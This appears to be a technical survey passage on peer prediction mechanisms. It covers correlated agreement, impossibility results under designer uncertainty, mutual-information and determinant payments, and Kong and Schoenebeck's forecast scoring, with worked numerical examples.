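An inverse matrix with entries such as 2 or −1 is not a strategy, because nobody can report an answer with those probabilities. The proof requires an inverse that is itself a strategy, and only permutation matrices have one.

The answer is still no. Suppose there are two equally common signals, and two participants see the same one 80% of the time. If the first participant misreports her signal a third of the time, the reports have the distribution of world B, in which honest reports match 60% of the time. Both distributions can be in $M$, since the two-task matching rule is strictly truthful for each.

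### What the signs cannot tell the designer

In the table for the photographs, swapping the first two rows gives (0.12, 0.18, 0.03) for ape and (0.18, 0.12, 0.03) for monkey. When the first participant answers "ape", the second now answers "monkey" more often than "ape". The first two rows of the Delta matrix also swap, but the two rows have the same signs, so the sign matrix does not change. A designer who knows only the signs has to allow for both tables. By Theorem 4.7, no payment rule is strictly truthful for both.

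The same argument works whenever two rows or two columns of signs are identical. For a designer who knows only the signs, CA's condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. If CA is not strictly truthful, no other mechanism is either. This follows directly from the theorem, but Zheng and colleagues do not state it. Shnayder and colleagues assume that the two participants are interchangeable, but knowing this doesn't help in this example because both tables are symmetric.

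If the designer also knows that the largest entry in each row and column of the Delta matrix is on the diagonal, the swapped table is excluded and the ordinary matching rule becomes strictly truthful. After seeing an ape, a participant expects about 0.22 from reporting "ape" and 0.03 from reporting "monkey".

The matching rule has a different weakness here. Two honest participants each earn 0.3066 per task on average, but if both call every ape and monkey "ape", they each earn 0.3288. Shnayder and colleagues consider mechanisms that score a pair of reports on the same task and subtract the score of a pair from different tasks. They prove that no table of scores would make such a mechanism strongly truthful in a case like this, even if the designer knew $\mu$ exactly.

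Their proof compares $A$, the score for two "apes" plus the score for two "monkeys", with $B$, the sum of the scores for the two mixed pairs. If one participant alone swaps the two names, the expected payment falls by $0.06\,(A-B)$, so $A$ must be larger than $B$. Both participants could instead call every ape and monkey "ape", or both could call them all "monkey". The average payment from these two strategies exceeds the honest payment by $0.0111\,(A-B)$, so at least one of them pays more than honesty.

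Shnayder and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.9, also for designers who know only the signs, that if any mechanism in the same class is strongly truthful for a given sign matrix, CA is too. Their proof also exchanges two rows with identical signs, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. Theorem 5.9 concerns strong truthfulness, which can also fail if the two participants are able to relabel their answers in different ways that together leave the sign matrix unchanged. CA can still be strictly truthful in that case. The conclusion from Theorem 4.7 concerns only strict truthfulness but covers every payment rule.

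### Knowing the distribution almost exactly

A mechanism can be strictly truthful even when answers are similar, if the designer knows $\mu$ well enough. Zheng and colleagues prove in Theorem B.1 that signals are elicitable for all distributions sufficiently close to a distribution $\lambda$, provided that $\lambda$ gives every combination of state and signals positive probability and that different signals always lead to different posteriors about the others' signals.

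When the designer knows $\lambda$ exactly, the payments of Miller and his co-authors need only one task to make honesty strictly best. With finitely many signals, honest reporting is better than any other report by some minimum margin. A small change in the distribution changes the posteriors only slightly, so they stay in the same cells and the same payments still work.

The required closeness depends on $\lambda$. In the photograph example, replacing both 0.18 and 0.12 with 0.15 makes the rows for ape and monkey identical, so no rule can separate the two signals. The absolute changes in the four entries add up to 0.12, so the designer's uncertainty, measured by this sum, must be below 0.12.

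### Grades from online courses

Shnayder and colleagues analysed peer grades from a large provider of online courses to find out how common similar answers are. They estimated a Delta matrix for each of 104 questions from 17 courses, using 325,523 assessments. The grading schemes had at most five options, most often three.

Signals were categorical for only about a third of the questions with three options, and for none with more. On average, the matrices for questions with four and five options had positive entries on and next to the diagonal, as expected from grades on a scale. About half of all questions had no two identical rows or columns of signs. For the others, a designer who knew only the signs could not make honesty strictly best with any payment rule.

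Three-option questions leave little room for CA to improve on matching. Suppose that the matrix is symmetric and each grade makes itself more likely. If two different grades also make each other more likely, both must make the third less likely, because each row sums to zero. The rows for those two grades then have the same pattern of signs. With four or five options, the patterns can differ even if neighbouring grades are positively correlated.

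These figures are somewhat uncertain, because estimates of entries close to zero can easily have the wrong sign. The analysis also assumes, as Shnayder and colleagues state, that the grades students gave were their honest impressions.

### Is a tie a problem?

Shnayder and colleagues argue that informed truthfulness is enough in practice, and CA is informed truthful for every distribution. With scores of 1 and 0, two honest participants each expect to earn the sum of the positive entries of the Delta matrix. No pair of strategies can earn more, because this sum already includes every positive entry and no negative ones. Someone who ignores their signal earns zero on average because the matrix's rows and columns each sum to zero.

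According to Shnayder and co-authors, researchers insist on strict truthfulness because a weaker requirement would allow a flat fee, and because people need a reason to obtain a signal at all. Informed truthfulness also rules out the flat fee and rewards people for obtaining a signal. They think relabelling is unlikely in practice because it takes coordination and brings no gain.

This is convincing if people either look at the photograph or don't, as in the model of Shnayder and colleagues, where effort is all or nothing. But a participant may see at a glance that an animal is not a leopard, and have to look closely to tell whether it is an ape or a monkey. CA pays nothing extra for the closer look, so informed truthfulness doesn't help a designer who needs that distinction.

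If the designer doesn't know the signs, she can estimate them from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues divide the tasks randomly into two halves, estimate a Delta matrix from each half, and use the signs from one half to score the other. Participants who distort the estimate can't earn more than honest reports would earn with the true signs, because that is the highest payment any strategies could achieve with any table of zeros and ones. With $n$ possible signals, on the order of $n^3\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ tasks are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that no combination of strategies earns more than $\epsilon$ above honest reporting and that ignoring the signal earns strictly less than honest reporting.

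The version of CA with estimated signs is not strictly truthful, even where CA with known signs is. If one participant swaps two answer labels throughout, the corresponding rows of both estimates also swap, and the payment stays the same.

### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a more general approach in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). They pay each participant the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. Shannon's version is

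$$\sum_{x,y}\mu(x,y)\log\frac{\mu(x,y)}{\mu(x)\mu(y)}$$

and Kong and Schoenebeck generalise it. Misreporting a signal, with or without randomness, can't add information about the peer's report, so it can't raise the payment. This holds whatever the peer does, and the resulting guarantee goes by the name of dominant truthfulness. As *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) defines it, honesty maximises a participant's expected payment regardless of the others' strategies, and strictly beats uninformative strategies if the others are honest.

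Schoenebeck and Yu identify CA as the member of this family that measures information by the total variation distance between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. This distance is half the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the Delta matrix, and it equals 0.3288 for the photographs.

The difficulty with Shannon's measure is that no fixed number of tasks gives an estimate that is exactly right on average. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, solved this problem with the determinant mechanism. If $U$ is the table of joint probabilities of two participants' reports, the expected payment is proportional to $(\det U)^2$. A strategy with matrix $T$ changes the table to $TU$, and

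$$(\det TU)^2 = (\det T)^2(\det U)^2$$

The determinant of a matrix of probabilities like $T$ lies between −1 and 1, so no strategy can raise the payment. With $C$ possible answers, the mechanism needs $2C$ tasks, the minimum given earlier for a designer who knows nothing about $\mu$.

In the earlier example, where two participants see the same signal 80% of the time, the determinant is 0.15. If one participant answers wrongly a third of the time, the determinant falls to 0.05 and the payment falls to a ninth of what it was. If that participant always answers wrongly, the determinant becomes −0.15 and the payment is the same as for truthful answers.

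The determinant mechanism does reward the closer look at the photographs. A participant who calls every ape "monkey" makes the determinant zero and earns nothing on average. But honest participants can also earn nothing on average, because with three or more possible answers the determinant may be zero even when the signals are correlated.

Aznag and colleagues prove that, with two possible answers and four or five tasks, the squared determinant is, up to scale, the only measure of mutual information that the designer can estimate without bias. With six tasks, other measures also qualify.

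None of these measures can penalise relabelling, as *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* shows in a short proof. Swapping the answers' labels cannot raise the payment, and swapping them back cannot raise it either, so the payment must be the same before and after the swap. Theorem 4.7 implies that a designer who knows nothing about $\mu$ cannot avoid such ties under any payment rule.

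### Recent guarantees

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that participants care only about their average score. In its mechanisms, if a participant's peer is honest, honesty gives the participant at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy, so it is best for anyone who prefers higher scores. A version of CA that converts scores into lotteries achieves this for any correlation between signals, provided the designer knows the signs of the correlations. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) evaluates and trains language models by how much one model's answer helps another to predict a third model's answer. If all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected reward. If their priors differ but are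 drawn independently from the same population and vary only within fixed bounds, honesty is, with high probability, an approximate equilibrium once there are enough models.

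## Asking for forecasts: the limits and the mechanism of Kong and Schoenebeck

A designer may want to know what participants believe about the hidden state, such as how likely a startup is to succeed, and not just what signals they saw. If there are too many possible states to ask for the probability of each, as with next month's gas price, she may ask only for a summary, such as the expected price. Zheng and colleagues study summaries that are linear in the posterior about the state:

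$$r_i = G\,\mu(\cdot\,|\,s_i)$$

Here $\mu(\cdot|s_i)$ is the list of posterior probabilities, and each row of the matrix $G$ assigns a number to every state. The report contains the expected value of each row's numbers under this posterior. If the states are 0, 1 and 2, the row (0, 1, 2) gives the mean and the row (0, 1, 4) gives the expected square. The identity matrix gives the whole posterior.

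### If the state becomes known later

Linear summaries are easy to elicit if the designer eventually observes the state. To elicit a mean, she can charge the participant the squared difference between the report and the state. The posterior (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) has a mean of 1.10, and a participant who holds it expects to lose 0.89 by reporting that mean. Any other report increases the expected loss by the square of its distance from 1.10.

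Abernethy and Frongillo (2012), in *A Characterization of Scoring Rules for Linear Properties*, described all the rules that work. Each one can be written with a convex function $f$ and its Bregman divergence, which is the gap at $x$ between $f$ and its tangent at $y$:

$$D_f(x,y) = f(x) - f(y) - \nabla f(y)\cdot(x-y)$$

For $f(x)=x^2$, the divergence $D_f$ is the squared difference. In a talk, Frongillo (2012) gave a short proof that such losses elicit expected values. If $\varphi(\omega)$ is the quantity whose expected value the designer wants, the expected loss from reporting $r$ is $D_f(\mathbb{E}[\varphi], r)$ plus a term that does not depend on $r$. If $f$ is strictly convex, the divergence is zero only when $r$ is the true expected value.

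### Two participants cannot be paid for a mean

Most linear summaries become impossible to elicit if the designer never observes the state. Zheng, Yu and Chen's Theorem 5.2 assumes that two participants' signals are conditionally independent given the state, and that the designer is "minimally uncertain" about how likely each signal is in each state.

The formal definition starts with a prior over the states and a set of possible accuracies for each participant. The designer's set $M$ contains every structure that combines this prior with one accuracy from each participant's set. Each set of accuracies is open, so if it contains an accuracy, it also contains all sufficiently similar ones. A designer who knows the prior exactly and every signal probability to within a thousandth can still be minimally uncertain.

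Under these conditions, scoring mechanisms can elicit a non-constant linear summary only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} G\\ \mathbf{1}^{\top}\end{pmatrix} = |\Omega|$$

where $\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ is a row of ones and $|\Omega|$ is the number of states. This means that the summary determines the whole posterior. With three states, the rows (0, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1) have rank 2, so the mean fails. The mean and the expected square together pass, because one can calculate all three probabilities from them. With two states, every non-constant linear summary passes. If there is only one task, the theorem rules out every payment rule.

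This example uses the construction from the proof. The states 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, the peer sees signal 0 or 1, and both participants report their means. The designer can't tell which of two worlds is true.

| | World C | World D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the peer sees 1, in states 0, 1 and 2 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.26, 0.38, 0.86 |
| Chance that the peer sees 1, overall | 0.50 | 0.50 |
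| Peer's honest report after seeing 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Peer's honest report after seeing 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Participant's posterior about the state | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.10, 0.43 |
| Participant's belief that the peer saw 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Participant's honest report | 1.10 | 0.96 |

In both worlds, the participant expects the peer to report 1.4 with probability 0.53 on this task and 0.50 on any other task, but the honest report is 1.10 in one world and 0.96 in the other. By Proposition 4.6, no scoring mechanism is strictly truthful for both worlds.

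World D differs from world C in two ways. First, 0.07 of the participant's posterior moves from state 2 to state 0. This changes the mean and, on its own, would lower the participant's belief that the peer saw 1 by 0.042. Second, the peer's accuracy changes by 0.06 × (1, −2, 1), which raises that belief by 0.042 and cancels the drop. The second change doesn't affect the peer's reports, because it alters neither how often each signal occurs nor the mean that follows from it. Whenever the rank condition fails, there is a direction in which the peer's accuracy can change without affecting the peer's reports.

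Dividing both changes by ten or a thousand gives another pair of worlds with the same problem, so more precise knowledge of the participants' accuracy does not help unless it is exact in some respect. If the designer asks for signals instead, knowing the distribution almost exactly can be enough, because a small change in the distribution does not change which report is honest.

If the peer reported the whole posterior, the designer could tell the two worlds apart. After seeing 1, the peer would report about (0.13, 0.33, 0.53) in world C and (0.17, 0.25, 0.57) in world D.

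### Scoring one forecast with another

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*, found a payment for whole posteriors that makes use of this. It requires conditionally independent signals and a designer who knows the prior $\mu(\omega)$. If two participants report the posteriors $r_1$ and $r_2$, each receives

$$\log \sum_{\omega} \frac{r_1(\omega)\,r_2(\omega)}{\mu(\omega)}$$

Although the formula compares two forecasts about the state, it works as a logarithmic score for predicting the peer's signal. By Bayes' rule, an honest peer's report satisfies $r_2(\omega)/\mu(\omega) = \mu(s_2|\omega)/\mu(s_2)$. The payment is therefore

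$$\log \frac{\sum_\omega r_1(\omega)\,\mu(s_2|\omega)}{\mu(s_2)} = \log q(s_2) - \log \mu(s_2), \qquad q(s_2) = \sum_\omega r_1(\omega)\,\mu(s_2|\omega)$$

The probabilities $q$ are the forecast of the peer's signal implied by $r_1$. They sum to one, and because the signals are conditionally independent, an honest $r_1$ gives the first participant's true posterior about the peer's signal. The term $\log\mu(s_2)$ does not depend on the first participant's report. Since the logarithmic score is highest on average for the true probabilities, no report earns more on average than the honest one.

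The designer does not need to know the peer's accuracy beforehand, because she gets it from the peer's report. She also never calculates the whole forecast $q$, because the logarithmic score depends only on the probability that $q$ gave to the signal the peer saw. The formula gives this probability divided by $\mu(s_2)$.

In the course where half the essays are good, an honest student reports a 65% chance that an essay is good after a good impression and 21% after a bad one. Two honest students each earn 0.09 if both impressions are good, earn 0.28 if both are bad, and lose 0.19 if they differ. A student with a bad impression expects to earn about 0.03 by reporting honestly and to lose about 0.04 by reporting 65%. Reporting the prior, 50%, always earns zero. If both students are honest, the average payment is the Shannon mutual information between their impressions, here about 0.015.

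The payment is minus infinity if two participants are certain of different states. This can't happen between honest participants, but very confident forecasts can still make the payments large.

### More than two participants

With $n$ participants, the designer can first combine the other participants' forecasts into one and use that in place of $r_2$. Zheng and colleagues give a formula for the combination, but the exponent in it is wrong. It should be

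$$g(\omega) \propto \frac{\prod_{j\neq i} r_j(\omega)}{\mu(\omega)^{\,n-2}}$$

The posterior after seeing all the other signals is proportional to $\mu(\omega)\prod_{j\ne i}\mu(s_j|\omega)$. Each forecast $r_j(\omega)$ is proportional to $\mu(\omega)\mu(s_j|\omega)$, so the product of the $n-1$ forecasts contains the prior $n-1$ times. Dividing by $\mu(\omega)^{n-2}$ leaves the prior in the product once, as it should be, but the paper prints the exponent as $n-1$. For two participants, $g$ should be the peer's report, which requires the exponent $n-2$.

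The error makes no difference if all states are equally likely, but it would destroy the incentives in the course where nine essays in ten are good. An honest peer reports 94% or 71%, and the printed formula turns these into 65% and 21%. A student who reports a probability $a$ that the essay is good would receive $\log(0.73a + 3.46(1-a))$ or $\log(0.24a + 7.86(1-a))$. In both cases the student would do best to report that the essay is certainly weak, whatever their impression of it.

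The correct formula gives these same payments if only half the essays are good but the designer believes that nine in ten are. This shows how much the mechanism depends on her knowing the prior.

### When forecasts can be elicited

Honesty is strictly best under Kong and Schoenebeck's payment only if no other posterior about the state gives the same prediction of the other participants' signals. Let $P_i^\mu$ be the matrix with entries $\mu(s_{-i}|\omega)$, with one row for each combination of the other participants' signals and one column for each state. A posterior $p$ gives the prediction $P_i^\mu p$, so different posteriors always give different predictions if the matrix has rank $|\Omega|$.

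Suppose there are two participants and three equally likely states, and the peer sees signal 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in these states. The posteriors (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both predict signal 1 with probability 0.5. A participant who holds one of these posteriors would earn just as much by reporting the other. The matrix has two rows, so its rank can't be 3.

Adding a third participant who is as accurate as the peer can solve the problem. The two peers disagree 32% of the time in states 0 and 2, and 50% of the time in state 1. Someone with the posterior (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) therefore expects them to disagree with probability 0.392, and someone with (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) with probability 0.356. The matrix now has rank 3, but the designer has to combine the peers' forecasts to benefit from this. If she compared the participant with each peer separately and added up the payments,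 the two reports would still tie.

Kong and Schoenebeck state their condition for strictness in terms of whether a system of equations has a unique solution. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) replaces it with a rank condition. In its setting, an analyst buys datasets from several providers and has no test data to check them. The analyst calculates a posterior from each dataset and applies the logarithmic payment. Both the number of equations and the matrix can be exponential in the size of the datasets, so Chen and colleagues also give a simpler test. If different states always lead to different distributions of data, it is enough for the other providers to have at least $|\Omega|-1$ data points in total. Two peers with one observation each are therefore enough for three states, as in the example.

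Theorem 5.3 in the paper by Zheng and colleagues shows that the rank condition is also necessary. If signals are conditionally independent and the designer is minimally uncertain, scoring mechanisms can elicit the posteriors only if $P_i^\mu$ has rank $|\Omega|$ for every participant $i$ and every $\mu$ in $M$. With a single task, the condition is necessary for all mechanisms.

The proof is shorter than that of Theorem 5.2. If the rank is too low, there is a direction $a \neq 0$ with $P_i^\mu a = 0$. Changing participant $i$'s posterior from $p$ to $p + \delta a$ then changes the honest report but not the prediction of the others' signals. Because the designer is uncertain about participant $i$'s accuracy, $M$ contains a structure with this changed posterior in which the others' accuracy, and hence their reports, stay the same. The result then follows from Proposition 4.6.

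This argument needs some leeway to vary the structure $\mu$ whose rank is too low while staying within $M$. The definition of minimal uncertainty doesn't guarantee this leeway for every member of $M$. Suppose $M$ also contained an isolated structure in which the peers' forecasts take values that occur in no other structure. The designer could recognise it from those forecasts and switch to payments designed for it, which might work even with a lower rank. The theorem holds if every structure in $M$ has this leeway.

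If the designer also knows the prior, the necessary and sufficient conditions coincide (Corollary 5.4). With one task, Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism then solves every such problem that can be solved, and with several tasks it solves every one that a scoring mechanism can solve (Corollary 5.5). Additional tasks therefore do not let scoring mechanisms solve more problems here, whereas they can when the designer asks for signals.

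The mechanism is the best possible only in this sense. The corollary does not compare the size of the payments, the designer's costs or the other equilibria. The corollary also depends on conditional independence, which can easily fail. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of two forecasters who both take the sex of a startup's chief executive into account, although it doesn't affect the startup's success. The designer can't avoid paying them for this shared prejudice.

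### What Kong and Schoenebeck's multi-task version adds

Under the single-task payment, two students can agree to report that every essay is certainly good, and this is also an equilibrium. In the course where half the essays are good, each student then earns $\log 2$, about 0.69, instead of the 0.015 they would earn by reporting honestly.

The multi-task version removes the incentive. Kong and Schoenebeck allow a family of formulas for it. Let $k$ be the sum inside the logarithm. In one of these formulas, the designer pays $1 + \log k$ for two forecasts on the same task and subtracts the average of $k$ for forecasts on different tasks. The students who always report "certainly good" now get $1 + 0.69 - 2$, about −0.31.

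No other pair of strategies does better than honesty. Suppose two signals occur together with probability $U$ on the same task and $V$ on different tasks. They contribute $U(1+\log k) - Vk$ to the expected payment, and this contribution is highest when $k = U/V$. Honest forecasts make $k$ equal $U/V$ for every pair of signals, because the signals are conditionally independent. The expected payment under honesty is again the mutual information.

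Kong and Schoenebeck call this version focal, which amounts to strong truthfulness for forecasts, meaning that only permuting the states can do as well as reporting honestly. Their theorem requires a known prior, conditional independence, independent tasks in random order, and at least two tasks for one of the participants. The forecasts must also be the only ones, up to a permutation of the states, that give the right $k$ for every pair of signals.

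Kong and Schoenebeck expect this uniqueness to be likely when there are many signals and few states, but it fails in the essay example. With two states and a prior probability $m$ of a good essay,

$$k = 1 + \frac{(r_1 - m)(r_2 - m)}{m(1-m)}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reported probabilities that the essay is good. If one student multiplies every distance from the prior by 1.5 and the other divides it by 1.5, no payment changes. The exaggerating student reports 73% and 7%, the cautious one 60% and 31%, and they earn as much as they would by being honest. More signals don't remove this tie as long as one of the students is never completely certain. With more than two states, similar ties exist whenever all honest forecasts lie strictly between 0 and 1. In these cases it is still true that nothing pays more than honesty, but some other strategies pay the same.

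The multi-task family can also keep payments within fixed limits. Chen and colleagues use a member of the family with bounded scores to pay for data collected day after day. They score each day's data against the other providers' data from that day and the next, then rescale the scores so that nobody receives a negative amount and the total stays within the budget. They need no assumptions about the distribution to bound the payments. However, someone without any data can make money by submitting invented data, and can make more by opening several accounts.
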